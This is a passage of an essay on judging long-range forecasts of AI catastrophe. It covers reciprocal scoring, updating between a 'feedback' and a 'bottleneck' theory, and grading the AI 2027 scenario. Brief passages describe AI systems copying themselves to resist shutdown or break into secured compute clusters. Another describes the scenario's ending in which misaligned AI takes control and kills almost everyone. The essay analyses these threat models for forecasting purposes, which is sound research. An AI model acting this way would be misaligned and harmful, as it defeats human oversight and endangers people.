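Near-term questions might also show why people such as Ana and Ben disagree. Suppose Ana gives event A a 60% chance, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 17% if it happens and 4.5% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 12%. Ben gives A a 20% chance, with risks of 6% and 1%, for an overall risk of 2%. Their estimates are ten points apart today, and would be 11 points apart if A happened and 3.5 if it didn't. If they compromise on a 38% chance of A, they should expect a gap of a little over six points. A would therefore be a good question for them, although if it happened, both would be more worried and their estimates would be no closer in percentage points.

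In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who were worried or sceptical about AI risk searched together for questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics, a little closer together than the figures Karger gave in his interview. The participants expected one of the best questions to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

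If ten such questions each closed 5% of the remaining gap, 60% of the original gap would be left. In practice, ten questions about AI by 2030 would overlap and close less. So near-term questions explained very little of this disagreement, even though the participants had spent weeks looking for the best ones.

One reason may be that the two groups disagree mostly about how quickly things will happen and how bad they will get. They were much closer on whether AI will seriously harm humanity within the next thousand years, through a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. The sceptics gave that a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. Events before 2030 may provide little evidence about whether the harm comes this century or much later.

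McCaslin and colleagues also note that less worried participants tended to value questions about concrete harm from AI, while more worried participants tended to value questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. They suggest that sceptics may see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people will solve when they need to. If so, a decade with little harm from AI would confirm the sceptics' view but would not reassure anyone who expects the danger to arrive with much more capable systems.

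People can also disagree about what a question means without realising it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure how to interpret a question about AI systems that keep copies of themselves running. It could mean starting a new copy when someone switches one off, which is fairly easy, or breaking into secured private computing clusters and running there, which is much harder, particularly for a large model that needs specialised hardware. Two people who read the question differently could each give a sensible answer and wrongly conclude that they disagreed about AI.

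Adversarial collaborations often end this way. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports that scholars who had completed one most often came away with a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey included only people who finished, and those who gave up may have learned less. A clearer account of the disagreement helps someone choosing between Ana's number and Ben's mainly by identifying what to investigate, since it doesn't settle which number to use.

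### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Nobody can score the links in a tree for decades, so forecasters have little incentive to estimate them carefully. Reciprocal scoring is meant to provide one. Organisers randomly assign people with strong forecasting records to two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. Organisers can score the predictions within days, even for a question about 2100.

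In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander explains why this might reward accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural answer for them all to settle on is the most accurate one they can find.

But forecasters could also settle on a different answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a large prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, or all three say 100 million, they win, and none of them can gain by switching.

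To rule out the lazy answers, the researchers assume that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling and that the others know it. The others then have to do the modelling too, because no other approach will produce a matching answer. This also requires everyone to believe that careful people will reach the same answer. That is reasonable for some questions, but Ana and Ben both thought carefully about AI catastrophe and ended up ten points apart.

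Forecasters may also hold back what they know. Suppose one of them finds an important article in an obscure language. If she doubts that anyone on the other team has seen it, she can best predict that team's answer by ignoring it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. However, whoever finds it also has to persuade enough teammates to move the median, which is harder when the evidence is unfamiliar or contradicts what the team believes.

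#### Evidence at short horizons

In the first test of reciprocal scoring, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring against outcomes. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a third group that had no reason to expect any scoring. The result, from a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, is evidence that predicting other people can motivate careful work. Because the questions had to resolve soon enough for the researchers to score them, the study can't show that careful work leads to accurate forecasts of 2100.

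In a second study, the researchers asked teams of superforecasters to predict one another's estimates of how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams converged on a ranking that the researchers think stands up well in hindsight. This task is closer to long-term forecasting because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a different policy, so the researchers had to judge the ranking against later studies rather than a known outcome.

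Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest pairing every long-term question with a reciprocal one, which asks forecasters to predict one another's answers. They expect, but have not shown, that accuracy will fade more slowly over longer horizons for forecasters who do this, because they know someone will soon check their answers. They also recommend giving credit to reciprocal scores only where these demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes.

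#### The danger of shared error

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that two teams can agree because they are making the same mistake. Reciprocal scoring would then reward them for it. For example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the gold medal that AI went on to win at the Mathematical Olympiad. If one of them had privately thought the chance was 50%, her best strategy under ordinary scoring would have been to say so, and she would have been far ahead three years later. Reciprocal scoring would have made it best for her to predict her colleagues' 2.3%, which would have hidden her more accurate forecast.

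Choosing teams with different views doesn't solve the problem. If specialists like Ana predicted the superforecasters' median for AI catastrophe, and superforecasters like Ben predicted the specialists' median, Ana would get the best score by saying 2% and Ben by saying 12%. Their answers would show that they understood each other, but wouldn't make either one's own forecast more accurate. To get a forecast from reciprocal scoring, the organisers have to draw both teams from the same pool, so the forecast will depend on whom they recruit, as Samotsvety's did.

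Reciprocal scoring is safer when most errors are individual, such as careless reading or arithmetic. It could help a group of skilled people produce consistent numbers for a tree. It is least helpful when the group shares a view of the world that may be wrong, which is the main worry with forecasts of AI catastrophe.

#### Good predictors of peers and what they believe

Nobody knows yet whether people who predict their peers well also have better judgement about the distant future, but researchers can check whether such people hold distinctive beliefs. Caviola and Saad (2025) checked this in *Futures with Digital Minds* by surveying 67 experts about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts estimated the chance that such minds will exist by 2040 and predicted the median answer of others in their field. They answered a similar pair of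 questions about how many members of the public will believe in digital minds.

Caviola and Saad then correlated skill at predicting peers with answers to the rest of the survey. Of about 50 correlations, four were significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce two or three. None remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On most subjects, the people who predicted their peers best gave much the same answers as everyone else.

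The one consistent pattern was that people who were better at predicting their peers expected the population of digital minds to grow faster after the first one appeared. Caviola and Saad asked how many years it would take for digital minds to have the same total capacity for well-being as a given number of humans. The correlation between skill and the number of years was −0.18 for a thousand humans, −0.29 for a million, −0.34 for a billion and −0.37 for a trillion. Caviola and Saad think the relationship may be real because the correlation gets stronger at each step. But someone who expects fast growth will give low answers to all four questions, so the correlations are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

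Caviola and Saad point out that skill at predicting peers may come from guessing who took the survey, based on their institutions and social circles, rather than from understanding digital minds. The professional forecasters did poorly at predicting their peers: on average, they expected their group's median for 2040 to be 30%, but it was 15%. There were only seven of them, so this may be bad luck, but a forecasting background didn't guarantee that they knew what other forecasters thought.

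Clancy treats the same skill as a reason to trust people with low estimates of risk. These results give that argument little support, because the better predictors in this survey expected faster change, if they differed from the other respondents at all. A user who prefers Ben because he predicts other superforecasters well may only be rewarding his familiarity with superforecasters.

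## Combining track records with theories

Even the best near-term questions would probably leave most of the gap between Ana's 12% and Ben's 2%, because Ana and Ben have different theories of how AI will develop. A theory is an account of what causes what, and people can use it to work out which of today's trends will continue. Outcomes can be evidence for one theory over another, much as they can be evidence that Ben forecasts better than Ana. But a theory and the person who holds it need separate scores, since how well someone forecasts doesn't always reflect how good their theory is.

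### Where the data run out

A forecaster who only extends a trend still relies on a theory, because the trend will continue only if its causes do. It is usually safe to assume that the causes will persist for a year, but that assumption needs an argument when the forecast covers several decades.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to forecast when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. They had been extrapolating METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knows how long those tasks must become before a company could do without programmers, and measurements of today's systems can't settle that. People also disagree about whether the length will grow at a steady rate or faster and faster, which new measurements will settle only slowly.

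They now prefer to start from uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI's help, and assume that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates, which the AI Futures Project published in the same update, are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when programmers become dispensable. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That puts the date 21 months away, in spring 2028. If uplift today were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, that growth would take about 44 months.

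One reader's more basic objection was that a tool that makes programmers 20 times faster still produces nothing without a programmer to use it. If that is right, no level of uplift marks the point where companies can do without people, and the calculation fails no matter how good the data are.

Forecasts based on theories are sometimes accurate years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about the next five years of AI were nearly all right. He got some of the timing wrong. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't come. This assessment comes from a friendly source, since Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is one of Kokotajlo's co-authors.

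Other confident theorists have done much worse. Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for implying that he forecast well without having scoreable forecasts. In the discussion that followed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others revisited a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had asked specialists how far their fields had moved towards human-level ability in 20 years. One estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, which implies another 380 years at the same pace. Christiano gave an OpenAI language model ten letter puzzles of the kind used in that specialist's research, and it solved nine. He thought Yudkowsky had been right to expect more from AI, but probably wrong that a small group could suddenly take over the world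 with it, since leading projects by then cost billions of dollars.

Even a careful theory can fail because of one wrong number. Ajeya Cotra once forecast the arrival of advanced AI from trends in computing. According to Scott Alexander's retrospective, quoted by a reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, she came close on spending and on the price of computing power. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at her rate and 243 times as efficient at the real one. She had relied mainly on a study of an easy task on which most of the improvement had already happened, and she had said she was least sure of this estimate.

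### Updating between theories

A user who can't tell in advance which theory is right can give each some weight and adjust the weights as outcomes come in. Suppose there are two theories. The feedback theory is that AI will soon do most AI research, so each generation of systems will speed up the next. The bottleneck theory is that slow experiments, scarce chips and cautious customers will keep progress gradual. If the risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 20% under the feedback theory and 1% under the bottleneck theory, the average with equal weights is 10.5%.

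Before the outcome of some near-term event is known, the user writes down the probability that each theory gives it. If the feedback theory has weight *w* and gives the event probability *p*, and the bottleneck theory gives it *q*, then after the event happens the feedback theory's new weight is

*wp* / (*wp* + (1 − *w*)*q*).

If the event doesn't happen, the user replaces *p* and *q* with 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. Finally, the user averages the two long-term risks again with the new weights.

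| Probability under feedback theory | Probability under bottleneck theory | Average risk if the event happens | Average risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 60% | 50% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 20% | 15.3% | 7.3% |

The size of the change depends on how far apart the theories' near-term probabilities are, not on how accurate either theory is alone. The 20% and 1% should also be the risks each theory implies once the outcome is known, because the event could change the risk within a theory as well as the weights, as it would in a conditional tree.

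Ana and Ben's disagreement can take the same form. If both accept the 20% and the 1%, Ana's 12% implies a weight of 58% on the feedback theory, and Ben's 2% implies about 5%. Suppose an event then happens that was 60% likely if the feedback theory is true and 20% likely otherwise. Ana would move to 16.3% and Ben to 3.7%, so their estimates would be further apart in percentage points even though both had updated correctly. Three independent events like this would take Ben from 2% to 12.4%, just above Ana's original estimate. If the probabilities were 60% and 50%, he would need 18 events to pass 12%.

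#### Where a forecaster's record comes in

Theories rarely come with probabilities, so someone has to judge how likely next year's event is under the feedback theory and under the bottleneck theory. Ben has practised on questions about next year, so he could be good at this even if he knows less than Ana about the theories.

However, these are conditional forecasts, and skill at ordinary questions may not fully carry over to them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasting systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People may not have the same weakness, but it would be worth testing Ben on some conditional questions first.

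The user also has to avoid counting the same outcomes twice. Suppose Ben holds the bottleneck theory, expected little from AI last year, and was right. Those outcomes already increase the weight of his theory, so giving Ben extra weight for forecasting them well would count them again. It is safer to measure Ben's skill on questions where the theories agree, and to use questions where they disagree to update between the theories.

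#### Correlated outcomes

Suppose five benchmarks each have a 60% chance of passing some level under the feedback theory and 20% under the bottleneck theory, and all five pass it. If the user treats the results as independent, they favour the feedback theory by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, and the average risk rises to 19.9%. But one strong new model could have produced all five results. In that case, under either theory, each later benchmark would have about a 95% chance of passing once the earlier ones had. The last four results would then hardly favour either theory, so the total would stay at about 3 to 1 and the average risk would be 15.3%. The user therefore needs to estimate in advance how likely each outcome is given the others.

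Different methods can be correlated too. In August 2026, Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because extrapolations of task length, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates for the automation of coding. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that the forecasters were consistent, but it is less informative about whether they were right.

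#### Theories revised after the fact

The method also fails if people change what a theory predicts after seeing the outcome. Suppose the bottleneck theory gave an event a 20% chance, the event happened, and a defender now says that the theory, properly understood, gave it 50%. If the user accepts the revision, the average risk is 11.4% instead of 15.3%. If defenders do this every time, the theory will never lose much weight, whatever happens.

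People should be free to revise their theories as they learn from what they see, but a revised theory should start with only the weight it would have deserved before the event. If the bottleneck theory's 50% had included 10% for a flexible version that gave the event even odds and 40% for the strict version, the average after the event would be 14.3%. The flexible version gains some credit, but the strict version still loses weight because its prediction was wrong.

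Real revisions are often reasonable but still make scoring harder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo had expected AI to automate coding once it had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. If task lengths double every four months, that change alone brings his date forward by about six months. Anyone who wants to know whether his theory was right also has to keep scoring the three-year version.

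Tetlock and colleagues want opposing schools to commit to predictions in advance, and propose "Lakatosian scorecards" to give the schools a reason to honour those commitments. The name refers to the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who distinguished revisions to a theory that lead to successful new predictions from those that only explain away failures.

#### When every theory is surprised

The formula compares only the theories on the user's list. Suppose an event happens that the feedback theory gave a 5% chance and the bottleneck theory gave 1%. With equal starting weights, the average risk of catastrophe rises to 16.8%, although both theories predicted badly. If the user had instead kept 10% of the weight for "something else", split the rest equally, and given "something else" a 50% chance of the event and a 5% risk of catastrophe, the average would start at about 10% and fall to 9.1%. These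 figures for "something else" are hard to justify, but leaving it out amounts to being certain that one of the listed theories is true.

### Theories that agree about the near future

Many disputes about AI would barely move under this method, because the people involved expect much the same events over the next few years.

#### Lifland and Erdil

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, thinks human-level AI is several decades away. When Lifland compared their views, his own median forecast was around 2031. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between the two is how they interpret benchmark progress. Someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still have long timelines, because high scores may be weak evidence that AI can do a whole job.

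If both men give a benchmark result a 60% probability, they are in the top row of the table, and the outcome favours neither. Even a perfect record on benchmark questions would not help settle their dispute. This may also partly explain why respondents with short and long timelines scored about equally in the AI Digest survey.

They could make progress with questions about how benchmark scores relate to real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench, which is meant to track AI research, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas actual research can involve millions of lines of code. Revenue is more direct evidence, because customers pay for work they find useful. AI revenue grew faster in 2025 than even people with short timelines expected. But a company can earn a great deal from AI that helps employees without replacing any of them, so Erdil could accept the revenue figures and keep his view.

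Evidence from inside AI companies bears more directly on the link, and in November 2026 it was mixed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its AI development was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But they measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which someone with Erdil's view would discount. Anthropic also redacted the most important evidence.

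In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks instead at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the tasks AI can reliably complete at these companies are much shorter than benchmarks imply, and that their length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. These figures are closer to what Lifland and Erdil disagree about than benchmark results are. If each of them wrote down what he expects the figures to be in a year, the outcome could change the user's weights in a way that another benchmark record could not.

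#### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In a written exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find something to bet on. Yudkowsky expected roughly business as usual until AI suddenly became able to transform or end the world. Christiano expected growth to continue smoothly, with weaker systems having large effects before stronger ones arrived. Yudkowsky pointed out that both of them would forecast the next few years by extending straight trend lines for as long as there were any to extend.

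Christiano offered to bet on almost anything. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often measurable trends break, and that this should show up in ordinary forecasts about profits, spending and particular laboratories' leads. The two men struggled to find bets, partly because they cared about different things. Christiano guessed that machine translation revenue would double each year rather than grow tenfold, while Yudkowsky paid little attention to revenue and more to what new systems could do.

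A large set of trends could in principle distinguish the gradual view from the abrupt one. Suppose the gradual view gives each of 50 independent trends a 4% chance of breaking in the next few years, and the abrupt view gives each a 12% chance. If two break, the result favours the gradual view by about 7 to 1. If six break, it favours the abrupt view by about 16 to 1. These probabilities are invented, and the test would measure how often trends break in general. It would bear on how AI transforms the world only if both sides agreed beforehand that the two were connected.

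Christiano thought it mattered that his view of advanced AI was tied to his beliefs about the near term, while Yudkowsky's might not be. If a theory makes no distinctive near-term predictions, near-term events can't count for or against it. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if they really agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky shouldn't later cite those years as support for his view.

By November 2026, Christiano was himself warning of sudden danger. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the overthrow of the government. This warning fits Yudkowsky's view, but it also fits a gradual one. Growth can be smooth and still become very fast, and a gradual view would also lead someone to expect AI to double the pace of research before it can do the research alone. In the discussion of Jotto999's essay,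 the commenter Zack M. Davis warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview makes an event less surprising is too subjective to count as a track record. To compare the two forecasters, the user would need probabilities that both gave before November, and doesn't have them.

### What AI 2027's early accuracy supports

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) sets out a theory in unusual detail. In its scenario, AI automates coding in early 2027 and about a year later reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best people at every intellectual task. Partway through that year, a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the leading company races on, and AI systems with their own goals keep improving themselves, gradually take control and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down briefly, switches to a safer design and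 keeps its systems under control.

The grading that put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025 combined predictions that did very differently.

| Prediction for 2025 | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading company is worth $500bn | June | October |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

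Lifland and Kokotajlo used the pace to calculate new dates, and even this simplest use of the grades required a theory about what drives progress. The scenario came out in April 2025 and had coding automated 1.75 years later, at the start of 2027. At 65% of the planned pace, that takes 2.7 years and happens at the end of 2027. At 75%, it takes 2.3 years and happens in mid-2027. These dates assume that the later stages will run at the same fraction of the planned speed as the early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this because they expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow. Before they allowed for that slowdown, the run from automated coding to superintelligence fell between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for it moved the run to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

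The rise from 65% to 75% is also hard to interpret. The August 2026 regrade gave a range of 70% to 90%, but it dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and some predictions about computing power, so part of the increase may come from the changed list. The regrade also included a clear miss. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a top priority by mid-2026, but it had not done so.

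A forecast's grade can also be too harsh if its starting estimate was too high. A forecaster might think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and predict that it will make it 1.5 times as fast in a year. She later learns that the starting figure was really 1.1, and a year on the figure is 1.3. She predicted the increase of 0.2 correctly, but measured from her original estimate, there has been no progress. The AI Futures Project told a reader that something like this had lowered its grade for research speed, because a METR study published after the scenario showed that its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

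The 75% also measures pace, not probability, so the user can't put it into the updating formula. The authors called 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were later. In a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, a critic's rival list of forecasts, one of them said the scenario was roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He therefore expected progress to be slower than in the scenario, and a pace of 75% may be close to what he thought most likely. To compare his theory with the critic's, the user would need the probability each gave to progress at about that pace.

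#### A surprise in the other direction

In November 2026, the same authors moved their forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds that AI would surpass human AI researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

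In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given acceleration of this kind only about a 4% chance. This resembles the case in which every theory gave the outcome a low probability. The result favours a feedback theory over one that gave the acceleration an even lower chance, but also suggests that the feedback theory lacked something important. thezvi thinks some people are overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. METR would not be surprised by a true pace from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end of that range the scenario would no longer look slow.

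#### The later stages

The frightening part of the scenario depends on three further claims: that automated research leads to an explosive improvement in AI, that the resulting systems have goals people didn't intend, and that people let them take control anyway. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the METR report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for the first claim, that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. That would require better AI to produce enough extra research, and the research to improve AI enough, for the loop to strengthen without more computing power. The loop could speed up research at first and still run out of improvements that are easy to find.

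Early accuracy is even weaker evidence about the systems' goals. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading observed that the grading is strict for benchmarks and revenue, but that nobody can grade a claim that a model shares its developers' aims until something goes badly wrong. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that he and his co-authors had made themselves choose specific goals for their fictional AI systems and gave that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They included many such details to make the scenario concrete, knowing that most would turn out wrong.

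The scenario's two endings share the same story until the committee's decision, so they give the same probability to everything that happened in 2025 and 2026. The scenario's accuracy in those years therefore can't be evidence for the ending in which nearly everyone dies over the one in which people keep control.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that AI automates coding by 2030, a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance of catastrophe otherwise. The overall risk is then 5%. If the scenario's early success convinced the user that automation was certain, the risk would double to 10%. Raising it further would require evidence that automation is more likely to lead to catastrophe than the user assumed, and no benchmark or revenue figure has tested that. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades another well-known forecast of fast progress, sensibly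 marks the predicted intelligence explosion and superintelligence as pending, regardless of the grades on earlier claims.

### Simulations built on theories

A single scenario leaves out the other ways events could go under the same theory. Lustick and Tetlock want to use computer simulations to explore them. They argue that intelligence analysts have two kinds of knowledge, neither of which is enough by itself. Specialists know particular countries well, and statisticians know how often events of a given type occur, but officials planning for a rare disaster need to know how its probability would change if they acted differently. A simulation based on causal theories can replay history with and without a policy, under different starting conditions and different luck.

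*Reaction* (2021) supports the use of simulations but rejects much of this account of them. It says modellers have been running large sets of simulations under different assumptions for about thirty years, and that Lustick and Tetlock ignored nearly all of this work. Its more serious objection is that the share of simulated runs in which an event happens depends on how the modeller chose the inputs, so that share is not the event's real-world probability.

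The same theory can give very different forecasts depending on how the modeller assigns probabilities to an uncertain input. Suppose a model of AI development ends in catastrophe if, and only if, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes less than a year. The modeller thinks the step will take between six months and five years. If the simulation treats every length of time in that range as equally likely, 11% of runs end in catastrophe. If it treats each doubling as equally likely, so that the step is as likely to take between six months and a year as between two and four years, 30% do. Neither way of assigning probabilities is obviously right.

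The critics also object to judging simulations by Brier scores. Several different models can reproduce the same history, so fitting the past doesn't show which model has the causes right. In politics, outside events also keep disturbing whatever the model describes. The critics would judge a model by whether it helps people plan. In one of their examples, researchers simulated home-grown terrorism under two rival theories and looked for policies that worked under both. A user could do the same with the feedback and bottleneck theories, and might find precautions worth taking whichever theory is true.

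Usefulness is a risky standard without accuracy, though. The critics also cite an energy model in which no run produced high oil prices between 2010 and 2020. They value it because it contradicted conventional wisdom at NATO and gave a clear causal explanation. But oil cost more than $100 a barrel for much of 2011 to 2014 before falling steeply, so the model's value to a planner depended greatly on which years the planner cared about. A planner could learn this by scoring the model's forecasts.

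Modellers of AI already adjust their simulations by hand. Halstead thought the AI Futures Project's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance that AI would automate coding by January 2030, and lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out. Earlier versions had left out the time it takes to retrain AI systems with new algorithms, an omission that had only recently come to light. Lifland had made a larger adjustment to an earlier model, moving its date from December 2028 to 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked better. By November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Ordinary forecasting skill probably helps with such adjustments, but Lifland, a skilled forecaster, now seems to have moved the date in the wrong direction.

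### Scoring theories through the people who hold them

Most theories of politics don't give probabilities for particular events, and it isn't clear that they should. They describe what tends to happen when other things are equal, but in practice other things are never equal. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), Tetlock accepts that it is unfair to dismiss such theories for failing to make testable forecasts. He proposes scoring the forecasts of theorists who take part in important policy debates, such as neorealists, who explain what states do mainly by the balance of power, and neo-institutionalists, who give more importance to international rules and organisations.

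According to Tetlock, a neorealist's forecasting record is weak evidence of whether neorealism is true, but much better evidence of how far to trust her when she predicts what a policy will do in a particular conflict. Comparing good and bad forecasters within a school might also show how the good ones combine general principles with knowledge of the case. For AI, the equivalent would be to score several people who hold the feedback theory and several who hold the bottleneck theory.

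Small groups would make even this modest aim difficult. Suppose each school has ten members, individual Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and one school's average is better by 0.03. The standard error of the difference is about 0.022, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. The gap could also reflect who joined each school, since the bottleneck theory would look good if careful people happened to prefer it.

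One way to test the theories separately from their supporters' forecasting skill is to ask the same people to forecast under both. Each person estimates how likely an event is if the feedback theory is true and how likely it is if the bottleneck theory is true, whichever they believe. Differences in skill then affect both theories, although people will probably forecast better under the theory they believe.

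A person can also be right for the wrong reason. Todd found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, and that someone who allowed 6 to 18 months for what the leaders expected within six would have done well. The leaders may have known things outsiders didn't. But they also have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, and anyone who promises it for those reasons will look accurate during a boom. The next slowdown would distinguish between the two explanations, though it might also hurt people who had trusted the promises.

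A good short-term forecaster can also build a flawed long-range model. Cotra came third out of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, but her long-range model badly underestimated how much algorithms would improve. Her survey result and the model's accuracy would each have been a poor guide to the other. Her basic idea of forecasting AI from computing power and algorithms may still be sound, since most of the model's error came from one input.

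To find out why a forecast was right, the user has to score the reasons behind it too. If Ana expects faster progress next year because AI will be writing most research code, she can also forecast the share of code that AI will write. If progress speeds up but people still write most of the code, she deserves credit for forecasting the speedup, but her theory should gain much less weight than if both forecasts had come true.
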